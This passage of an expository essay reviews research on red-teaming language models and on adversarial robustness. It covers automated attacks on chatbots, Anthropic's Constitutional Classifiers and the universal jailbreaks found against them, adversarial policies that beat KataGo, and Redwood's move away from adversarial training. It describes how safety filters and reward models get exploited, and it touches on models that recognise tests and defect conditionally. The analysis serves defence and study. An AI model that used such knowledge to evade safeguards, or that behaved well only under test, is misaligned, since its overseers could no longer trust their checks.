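Methods that succeeded more often produced less varied questions. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the attacker had settled on one theme that worked. A developer who fixed that theme would see the failure rate fall sharply but learn little about the chatbot's other weaknesses. Varied questions cover more kinds of failure, though repetitive ones better represent an attacker who has found something that works.

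The trade-off is not inevitable. With a much smaller attacker of 7 billion parameters, stronger selection of few-shot examples raised the share of offensive replies from 5.4% to 13.4% with no loss of variety. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%, so part of the increase came from ruder questions. Offensive replies to such questions are less worrying than offensive replies to innocent ones.

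Automated attacks also exposed failures that people had missed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them did not appear in the earlier dataset of human attacks. The chatbot's replies also tended to become more offensive as a conversation with the attacker went on, so testing only single questions understates the problem.

### Errors by the judging classifier

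All of the rates in the table depend on a classifier that was right 84.5% of the time on its own test data. That is a serious limitation when failures are rare. Suppose that it catches 80% of offensive replies and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If 1% of the replies are really offensive, it flags

$$0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.03 \approx 3.8\%$$

of them, almost exactly the zero-shot result, and four out of five flagged replies are false alarms. Many of the replies printed in the paper are plainly offensive, so the real figure is not zero, but the measured 3.7% doesn't settle what it is.

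Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the same classifier supplies the reward and scores the final test. An attacker can raise its reward by making the chatbot misbehave or by drawing out harmless replies that the classifier mistakes for offensive ones. Such mistakes could explain some of the rise from 3.7% to 42.3%, but only people reading the replies could establish how much. Redwood's trained adversary had a similar problem.

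The classifier also made at least one systematic error. The hostile person always spoke first in its training data, so it had learned to treat opening remarks as suspect and rated the attacker's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. When the researchers put a greeting before each question, so that the question no longer came first, the share of questions rated offensive fell by a factor of 3.5.

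Missed failures matter more for anyone who wants a guarantee. Suppose that a chatbot answers $n$ questions, the classifier flags nothing, and it misses a share $m$ of real failures at random. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of

$$\frac{3}{n\,(1-m)}.$$

With 500,000 questions and a classifier that misses one failure in five, the bound is 7.5 in a million. But if the classifier never detects a certain kind of failure, $m$ is 1 for that kind and there is no bound. Perez and colleagues give the example of a hate-speech classifier, which will not detect misinformation. They recommend lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more failures and having people or other classifiers check what it flags.

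Some of their tests did not use the classifier. They searched the replies to the 500,000 questions for any run of 13 words that also appeared in the chatbot's training data, and found 1,709 cases. They also generated 100,000 questions about telephone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies contained one. A computer can make such checks with few mistakes, but a match is not always harmful. Only 479 of the 2,790 different numbers came from the training data, and about 200 of those were public helplines, sometimes given out in the wrong context.

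### Human attackers at Anthropic

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 American crowdworkers to hold conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it say something harmful. They collected 38,961 attacks. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the attacker picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is.

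The assistant came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and in four types:

- A plain language model saw one example of a conversation.
- A prompted model saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- A rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies and offered the two with the best harmlessness scores.
- The last type learned by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which training rewards a model for replies that score well on human preferences.

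The researchers measured the attacks' success in two ways. Attackers rated each of their attempts from 0 to 4, and the scoring model rated the assistant's worst reply in each conversation. By the scoring model's ratings, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three types showed no trend with size. The attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type.

This disagreement between the two measures weakens the paper's best-known result. RLHF trains a model to maximize a harmlessness score, so the training partly guarantees a good score, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge. The attackers did not report that larger RLHF models were clearly harder to break. The result may still be real, because crowdworkers' ratings are noisy, but it has less support than it would if it appeared in both measures.

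Rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack at most sizes, although the largest RLHF model matched them on harmlessness scores. The researchers thought rejection sampling often succeeded by producing evasive replies. Unlike Redwood's filter, the method has no threshold, so it offers the best two of 16 replies even if all 16 are harmful. The prompted model did no better than the plain one, which surprised the researchers because the same prompt had worked well in earlier tests without live attackers.

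To find out whether people agree on what counts as a success, three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations. The paper reports Fleiss's kappa, which compares observed agreement $P$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Among the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Leaving out the attacker raised the second figure to 0.55. If raters call 35% of attacks successful, which is about how often the attackers did, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters disagree on roughly 23% of them. That is more than twice the rate for Redwood's adversarial examples. With so much disagreement, nobody can meaningfully say that one model fails 1% of the time and another 2%.

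The attackers also covered the possible failures unevenly. About 50 of them produced 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template to finish more tasks, since most attackers were paid by the task. None of the attacks asked for harmful computer code, though the models had trained partly on code. When Anthropic staff tried attacking the models informally, they found successful types of attack that were absent from the 38,961 attacks.

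### Probing Sparrow rule by rule

DeepMind tried to make success easier to judge by asking testers about specific rules. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that could search the web for evidence. They wrote 23 rules for it, including bans on making threats and offering financial advice. In *adversarial probing*, a tester received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had.

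Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. It was much more resistant than the same language model with only a prompt, but training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect testers' well-being, and suspected this was one reason. Web searches may also have hurt, because the chatbot could find pages that supported a bad answer.

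Some of the probing conversations also served as starting points for reinforcement learning, together with hostile questions generated by the method of Perez and colleagues. Others were used to train a *rule model* that estimates how likely a conversation is to break each rule. Training only for replies that people preferred made the chatbot more popular but also more likely to break rules. Adding either the hostile conversations or the rule model reduced rule-breaking, and adding both worked best.

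The way Sparrow combines these scores shows how far its goal was from zero failures. It drafts eight replies and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{e^{R}}{e^{R} + e^{\bar R}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n},$$

where $R$ is a reply's preference score, $\bar R$ is the average preference score, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. Suppose that a reply is 90% likely to break one of 23 rules and certain to follow the others. The second factor is then $0.1^{1/23}$, or about 0.90, so the near-certain violation costs the reply only 10% of its score. A slightly more appealing answer could make up for that. Redwood's filter would reject a sentence for a 90% score however good it was.

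### What a failed attack shows

None of these three papers promises zero failures. Perez and colleagues describe their method as one that complements manual testing but cannot find every oversight. Ganguli and colleagues found many harmful replies even from their safest models and state that none of these models was perfectly safe. Glaese and colleagues present a trade-off between helpfulness and rule-following and look for the best balance.

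These goals are sensible for failures such as offensive replies, which are low-stakes in Christiano's sense, so halving the rate halves the harm. But a model with a failure rate like Sparrow's would not stop a persistent attacker. If every attempt has the same 8% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts works is $1 - 0.92^{30}$, or 92%.

A run of failed attacks is harder to interpret than a successful one. If 1,000 attempts by crowdworkers all fail, the rule of three suggests that the next attempt by a similar crowdworker has less than a 0.3% chance of succeeding. This estimate doesn't cover an expert with more time, or methods that nobody in the group thought of, such as the attacks that Anthropic's staff found informally. Failed attacks also don't rule out conditional defection.

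Perez and colleagues point out that outsiders need only one success while the developer has to stop every attack, and that an attack on one model often works on another. But the developer can test before release, run as many attempts as its computers allow, and look at the model's weights and training data. A developer's failed attacks are therefore better evidence of the model's reliability than an outsider's, though they are evidence only about the attacks it tried.

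### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic returned to filters to prevent a more dangerous failure, a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. The output classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

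Anthropic wrote a *constitution*, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate examples of each, whereas Redwood had needed people to label its training examples. If a new danger appears, developers can change the list and generate new data. This is cheaper than collecting hundreds of thousands of labels, but the classifiers then depend on how well the list and the models that generate the examples cover the real danger.

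The aim was to stop *universal jailbreaks*, strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argued that a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps of a difficult process, so an occasional harmful answer adds much less risk than a universal jailbreak. This goal is considerably less strict than Redwood's standard, under which a single injury was a failure.

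Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to the unprotected model's. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through text that the classifier had already flagged.

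The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic therefore trained a second version, this time covering only chemical weapons, and tested it automatically on attacks that it had kept out of the training data:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 14% | over 95% |
| Added refusals on real traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% |

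The share of attacks the system did not refuse thus fell from 86% to under 5%. But people spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the second version had the low refusal rate and cost. A fixed set of attacks is an easier test than people who can adapt, so these results do not show that a single system was both robust and practical.

### Cheaper filters in 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in the 2025 design and tried to fix them while using less compute. They first replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the question. This was more robust but used 50% more compute.

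They then split the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first classifier's threshold can be low because a false alarm adds only a little computation. However, the second classifier can't correct a miss, because it never receives the conversation.

The final version uses a *linear probe* for the first stage. As the chatbot writes, the probe takes the activations $\psi_t$ that the chatbot has already computed for token $t$ and calculates a score

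$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from training. It averages the scores over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a refusal. This takes almost no extra work. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters.

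The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which averages the scores of the probe and a separate classifier with nearly equal weights. The combination works better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

For each design, paid attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that got answers to at least six of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Compute is given relative to the 2025 design.

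| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to measure. The refusal rate is also far below the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but most of that drop came from reconfiguring the old design, which then refused only 0.073%. These rates are averages over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Used alone, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may notice the filter more than the averages suggest.

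The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. If that design were no better than the 2025 one, a difference at least this large in its favor would occur about 15% of the time. For the three newer designs together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, the figure is about 5%. Even that figure assumes that each query is an independent trial, and the questions, payments and chatbots behind the filters changed between rounds.

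Anthropic's one failure in 1,736 hours is not directly comparable to Redwood's one in 26 minutes, because they counted different things as failures. Redwood counted every sentence with an injury. Anthropic would not have counted an attack that got full answers to five of its eight questions.

In the paid testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions from either two-stage design, while four did from the 2025 design and one from the exchange classifier. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. The paid attackers' failure on that design was therefore a poor guide to what more capable people could do, and the same may be true of the final design.

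## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak adversaries

Redwood blamed some of its classifier's failures on the small size of its models, which left open the hope that more capable models would be reliable in the worst case. Go is a good test of this hope because the best programs play far better than any person. A loss is a clear failure, and a computer can score the games, which lets researchers train an adversary automatically over a million games.

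Go favors the defender in other ways. An attacker can only place a stone or pass. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, training a program to win also trains it to resist opponents. In theory, idealized forms of *self-play*, in which a program learns by playing against itself, converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions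 examined before each move. KataGo played about as well as a weak professional without search and was superhuman above 128 visits.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a much smaller network to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it searched ahead, it predicted the replies with KataGo's network, which it could run on any position without access to the weights. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game to KataGo, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of the program. They moved on to stronger versions as it began to win, then let the final version search more and more.

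Their first adversary exploited the way games end. A game of Go is over when both players pass, and under the rules used, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner, left stones elsewhere and waited for KataGo to pass. Trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move, but it won only three. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

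Training against the patched program produced an adversary with a different strategy. It builds a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround them with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game. A human player would capture the small group inside first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows the results against the unpatched KataGo.

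| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. The researchers gave it a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

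Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers this to 10%. The adversary beat KataGo despite being weak at Go in general. It lost to one of the researchers, who was a novice, and earned a beginner's rank in over 2,300 games on a public server.

Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the server, and he won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. Other people have since beaten several top programs in the same way.

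### Three defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on such positions for much longer. One new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits, again using rings. Another exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This *gift attack* won 91% of games at 512 visits but rarely worked against much deeper search.

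In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the first adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the second's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older adversary, which learned to build bigger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The adaptation took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the version of KataGo it beat.

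The second defense automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. It quickly learned to beat each adversary over 95% of the time, and the final version could beat all the earlier adversaries. But the adversary from the last round still won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

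A real attacker would not have had the intermediate versions to practice on, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries with access only to the final version. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, so the defense offered some protection when KataGo searched deeply. The defense also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go, with the original version winning 66% of its games against the defended one.

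To a person, the rings from different rounds were nearly the same attack, and anyone who could stop one could probably stop them all. But KataGo had to learn many of them separately, so the defense took a lot of compute because somebody had to find each variation first. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114. At that rate, finding 100 attacks would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than twice the compute originally used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggested that relaxed or latent adversarial training might find attacks with less compute.

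The third defense replaced the network's design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighboring points. Wu had suggested that the network uses a local rule to determine whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program by self-play using a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

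The new program had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a version adapted to it won 78% at 65,536 visits. In one position with a ring, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, although Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%.

The table compares the ring-capturing adversaries. The last column includes the cost of any earlier adversary that the researchers started from.

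| Program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defense | 97% | – | 10% |
| After 5 months of training on ring positions | 47% | – | 13% |
| After 1 year | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| After 1.4 years | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

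These figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because some adversaries trained for longer than others. The last share is so high mainly because the transformer program had little training. Training the program took 563 GPU-days, and adapting the adversary to it took 409.

With the convolutional design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. But self-play cannot be the whole explanation, because KataGo continued to lose rings after training on many examples of them.

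### FAR AI's argument about helper models

Several of the Go researchers worked at FAR AI, a nonprofit laboratory. In March 2023 FAR AI published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which drew a broader lesson from the first attack. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use *helper* models to train or check it, such as a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers. If the helper has exploitable weaknesses, training the main system to satisfy it may produce a system that exploits them instead of doing what people want. The main system does not have to intend this, because training favors whatever scores well. Reward models for language models, for example, give high scores to some gibberish, so developers have to keep the trained model close to the original.

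FAR AI rated the risk for several methods and called its ratings subjective:

| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone) | Medium | High | High |
| Amplifying a model that imitates people | High | Low | Medium |
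| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing a model without training on the results | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Christiano had hoped to keep the overseer ahead of the model by amplification. FAR AI compared this to KataGo's search, since both improve a network's answers by calling it many times. Search with 32 visits defeated the passing strategy, but even ten million visits could not reliably stop the ring strategy. An overseer made of many copies of one model might likewise keep a weakness they all share. The comparison is loose, because amplification would break a question into different parts, and one of them might reveal the mistake.

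FAR AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. It gave a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. By "solve" it meant that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, so limited losses would be tolerable. Because a decade of work on robustness had brought only modest progress, FAR AI was more enthusiastic about *fault-tolerant alignment*, which means designing alignment methods that still work when some of the models are exploitable. It suggested several measures:

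- Keep the main system from querying any helper that its training does not require.
- Use several independent checks of different kinds, so that one may still give a warning if the others fail.
- Start from a model that imitates people and limit how hard training pushes it toward a high score.
- Periodically return the main system to an earlier state and retrain it with the updated overseer, which then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same attack.

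The first and third measures reduce the pressure on the helpers without making them more robust. The second works only if the helpers fail in different ways, but the ring strategy beat programs from several separate teams. FAR AI acknowledged that attacks often transfer between models and that its proposal needed more work. The last measure also requires someone to notice the exploit; otherwise the updated overseer will have the same weakness.

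### Raising the attacker's cost

A defense may be good enough if it makes attacks too expensive. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more compute against the defended KataGo than against the original. They thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo too expensive to exploit. Tseng and colleagues turned this into a measure of robustness. For a program $\pi$ and a level $p$, it is the least training compute that produces an adversary $\pi'$ able to win at least a share $1-p$ of games:

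$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi'}\big\{\,\mathrm{compute}(\pi') : \Pr(\pi' \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p\,\big\},$$

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than the program. An experiment can show only that $R_p$ is no higher than some figure, because a cheaper attack may exist. At $p = 0.5$ it is never above the program's own training cost, since an identical program would win half the games.

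The two adversaries that stalled at 4% and 5% are the best evidence that the compute needed to find an attack can rise. But the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so stalled training is weak evidence of what a longer attempt would find.

The effort of finding an attack also matters less once other people can copy it. The team's expert reproduced the big-ring strategy on his third attempt, against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Every later attacker can skip the search, whereas the doubled attack time on Redwood's classifier measured the work of finding each new failure. The defender can train against the known attack, which takes few resources and quickly stops it. That may be enough when the stakes are low.

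The compute needed to find an attack protects a helper model even less, because the attacker is the main system's training process, which may use far more compute than the helper's training did.

### How far the Go results apply to language models

The Go experiments are strong evidence that excellent average performance does not guarantee worst-case reliability, but weaker evidence about how hard reliability would be to achieve in a language model. KataGo must choose a move every turn, and one mistake can lose the game. A language model can refuse a request or, as Christiano hoped, stay well away from anything irreversible. A novice can learn to avoid the ring strategy from a short verbal explanation, but KataGo cannot use one. Language models can follow written warnings, which might help them resist whole classes of attack.

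The researchers also trained the adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as their budget allowed. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can watch for repeated attacks and update the model, but it loses this advantage if it publishes the weights. Other ways of training a Go program might also work better. Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents, which they had not tried.

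In other respects, language models are harder to protect than Go programs, because their inputs are unrestricted and no automatic check recognizes every harmful answer. Tseng and colleagues therefore expected robustness to be even harder to achieve outside Go.

A lost game of Go is also a benign failure in Christiano's sense, because KataGo misevaluates the position but its moves are still aimed at winning. The loss is weak evidence about whether a capable system can learn never to pursue a harmful goal. It is more relevant to filters and reward models, which also have to evaluate whatever input an adversary gives them.

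## Why research effort moved to other work

Redwood Research was still pursuing worst-case reliability when it published its critical reassessment in September 2022. It called adversarial training one of the most promising ways to solve high-stakes alignment and planned further experiments on simpler tasks. By the end of March 2023, it had largely abandoned those experiments. Most of the evidence about its reasons comes from its own staff, an adviser and outside critics, so this evidence explains Redwood's decision better than the shift across the field.

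### From adversarial training to interpretability

Like the injury project, the new tasks were hard because an attacker could use any input. But a computer could recognize each failure, so Redwood no longer had to wait for labelers. Redwood wanted to learn which search methods find failures in language models and whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training works.

Redwood tried several of these simpler settings for several months, made less progress than it wanted and stopped, according to a 2023 account by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood on this work. He thought it should have been able to decide to stop after one or two months. Part of the delay came from not knowing the earlier research well, and the team once spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem. Redwood's March 2023 list of research projects included nothing from these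 experiments, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough they were.

Redwood had already worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Greenblatt did this for a while without using a model and that it "didn't go anywhere". At the time, they thought ARC might make enough theoretical progress within a couple of months to offer a good solution to alignment, but that did not happen either.

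Greenblatt then moved to *interpretability*, the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs. Shlegeris dates the start of Redwood's interpretability work to around December 2021, so Redwood began it before publishing the injury results and pursued both lines of research for a time. By March 2023, four of the six research projects Redwood listed were about interpretability and one was about adversarial training.

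One of the four is *causal scrubbing*, which Redwood published in December 2022 as a way to test explanations of a network's behavior. Such an explanation implies that some activations don't matter for the behavior, so researchers replace those activations with ones from other inputs and measure how much of the network's performance remains. If the explanation is right, nearly all of it should remain. When Redwood tested explanations that researchers had offered, the scores were unimpressive.

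Greenblatt had meanwhile tried to explain how models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He found many small heuristics, some of which corrected others, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model. This also made relaxed adversarial training look less promising, because Hubinger had concluded that his scheme had little chance of working without very good transparency tools. Greenblatt cautions that results on such small models may not fully transfer to larger ones, though he suspects larger models are mostly no easier to understand.

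In December 2022 Shlegeris decided that this kind of interpretability looked much less promising than it had a year earlier. Redwood spent the first half of 2023 looking for problems where access to a model's internals would have an advantage over studying its behavior. One project tried to detect backdoors while a model was running, but simple methods did better than the sophisticated ones Redwood had started with. Later that year Redwood turned to limiting the harm that a misaligned model could do.

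### The 2023 critique and the replies

On 31 March 2023 a group that included two alignment researchers published an anonymous critique of Redwood titled *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They put Redwood's funding at about $21 million, of which two thirds paid for its own operations and the rest for an office it shared with other organizations. They thought Redwood had produced too little research for that money.

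The critics called the failure of Redwood's injury project "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of machine learning researchers had worked on adversarial examples for almost a decade, and the best image classifiers still misclassified more than half of the pictures in a standard test after barely perceptible changes. Redwood had chosen the harder version of the problem, with unrestricted inputs, on which researchers had made almost no progress for images. The critics expected such a project to fail without a major new insight. They thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by searching the literature better and consulting specialists more.

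Steinhardt replied that anyone can tell a convincing story after the fact about why an ambitious project was bound to fail, and that people had predicted failure for many of his own most successful projects. He blamed Redwood's execution, not its choice of problem, and thought it should have noticed sooner that its methods were unlikely to work. He also thought it was a mistake to take on two ambitious goals at once: defending against unrestricted inputs and using a definition of catastrophe that only people could apply. As he remembered it, Redwood cared mostly about unrestricted inputs and had chosen a definition that relied on human judgment somewhat arbitrarily. But Ziegler had given reasons for deliberately relying on human judgment, so the people involved disagreed about how much it mattered.

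The critics then revised their text to say they objected more to the lack of a new approach than to the choice of problem. This narrowed the dispute considerably, since both sides now thought Redwood could have made better use of earlier work.

Another commenter thought image classifiers were the wrong comparison. He estimated that perhaps 100 papers had already collected text that fools a model and trained on it, but he still considered the area underexplored and was glad Redwood had tried. A member of the Redwood team answered that fooling one of Meta's classifiers from that line of work had taken about ten minutes by hand, whereas fooling Redwood's had required the rewriting tool. This suggests that Redwood had achieved more than some earlier projects, but it is one person's informal test, and the two classifiers did different tasks.

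### Competing explanations

Weak results are the best-supported explanation for Redwood's decision, because Steinhardt, who took part in the work, gives them as the reason it stopped. They do not explain why Redwood took up interpretability, which it had begun earlier. The explanation also fits poorly with Redwood's own statement that poor choices could account for the injury results. If they did, a few months of unpublished experiments were little reason to abandon the method. Weak results did not end all such work, and in 2024 other groups published new defenses for Go programs and new forms of latent adversarial training.

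A change in Redwood's view of which research is useful may also have contributed. Shlegeris now says Redwood should have looked for safety measures that are fairly easy to carry out but that companies might neglect, especially companies moving fast with few resources for safety. Greenblatt worries that Redwood has overcorrected and now attempts too little ambitious research. A program aimed at zero failures fits Shlegeris's approach poorly because the guarantee has no value until the program has nearly succeeded. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt were discussing Redwood's years of interpretability research, so applying this reasoning to adversarial training is an inference.

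Redwood said that the injury task was too far from misalignment because its classifier failed by misunderstanding stories. That is a good reason to drop the injury task, but it does little to explain why Redwood dropped adversarial training, since its first response was to propose tasks on which only a capable model could fail. The experiments it chose instead had a different advantage in that a computer could check them quickly.

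Critics argued that the project failed because too many people were already working on the problem, but Redwood's staff did not give this as a reason for leaving. Steinhardt's account supports part of the argument, because ignorance of existing research did slow Redwood down. But Redwood moved to interpretability, which the critics described as similar to much existing academic work, so a wish to avoid crowded fields cannot have been the deciding reason. Far fewer people were also working on Redwood's specific problem, since most academic work concerned small changes to images.

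Conditional defection is a deeper problem, because a model that recognizes tests may behave well in all of them. Researchers knew this in principle from Christiano's and Hubinger's essays, well before Redwood started its work on adversarial training. "Sleeper Agents" provided the clearest experimental evidence in 2024, after Redwood had stopped that work. Test recognition therefore better explains why alignment researchers had little reason to return to adversarial training than why Redwood left it.

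Commercial demand also changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers needed to find out what their models could do and to stop people from misusing them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes one result, the frontier safety policy, which sets out how a developer will keep the risks of its most advanced models at an "acceptable level". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. The first company piloted such a policy that September, and METR later counted twelve. These policies created work for people who could measure dangerous abilities or test safeguards, but did not require that failures be impossible.

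This explanation fits the field's direction but not the timing of Redwood's move. DeepMind and Anthropic published their red-teaming papers before ChatGPT's release, so they were already interested in measuring and reducing failures. In their podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt attribute Redwood's changes to what they learned from their research and to their views about the future of AI. It is still plausible that the new demand affected where younger researchers went and what the companies paid for, but none of these accounts measures that effect.

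### The case for continuing

Redwood's optimism in 2022 rested partly on the value of success. It believed that a reliable injury filter would be the first deep learning system to avoid, with extremely high reliability, a catastrophe that is hard to define formally. Researchers could then have removed parts of the method one at a time to learn which were necessary. Removing parts from a system that does not work reveals little about what a working system needs.

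Preventing misuse is another reason to continue work on adversarial robustness. Aidan O'Gara argued in a December 2023 post, listed on the Alignment Forum's *Adversarial Training* page, that such robustness could help prevent catastrophic misuse. In misuse, the opponent is a person who has to find a way around the safeguards, rather than a model hiding its own plan. Developers can pay other people to look for the same weaknesses, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. Safeguards that only make attacks slower and more expensive also help, because some attackers will give up.

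This argument justifies more research on adversarial training, but with a less strict goal than zero failures. FAR AI's argument about helper models is more relevant to alignment, since a system in training may learn to exploit a weak reward model even if no person attacks it. Neither argument depends on catching a model that deliberately behaves well during tests.

### Passing tests as evidence against scheming

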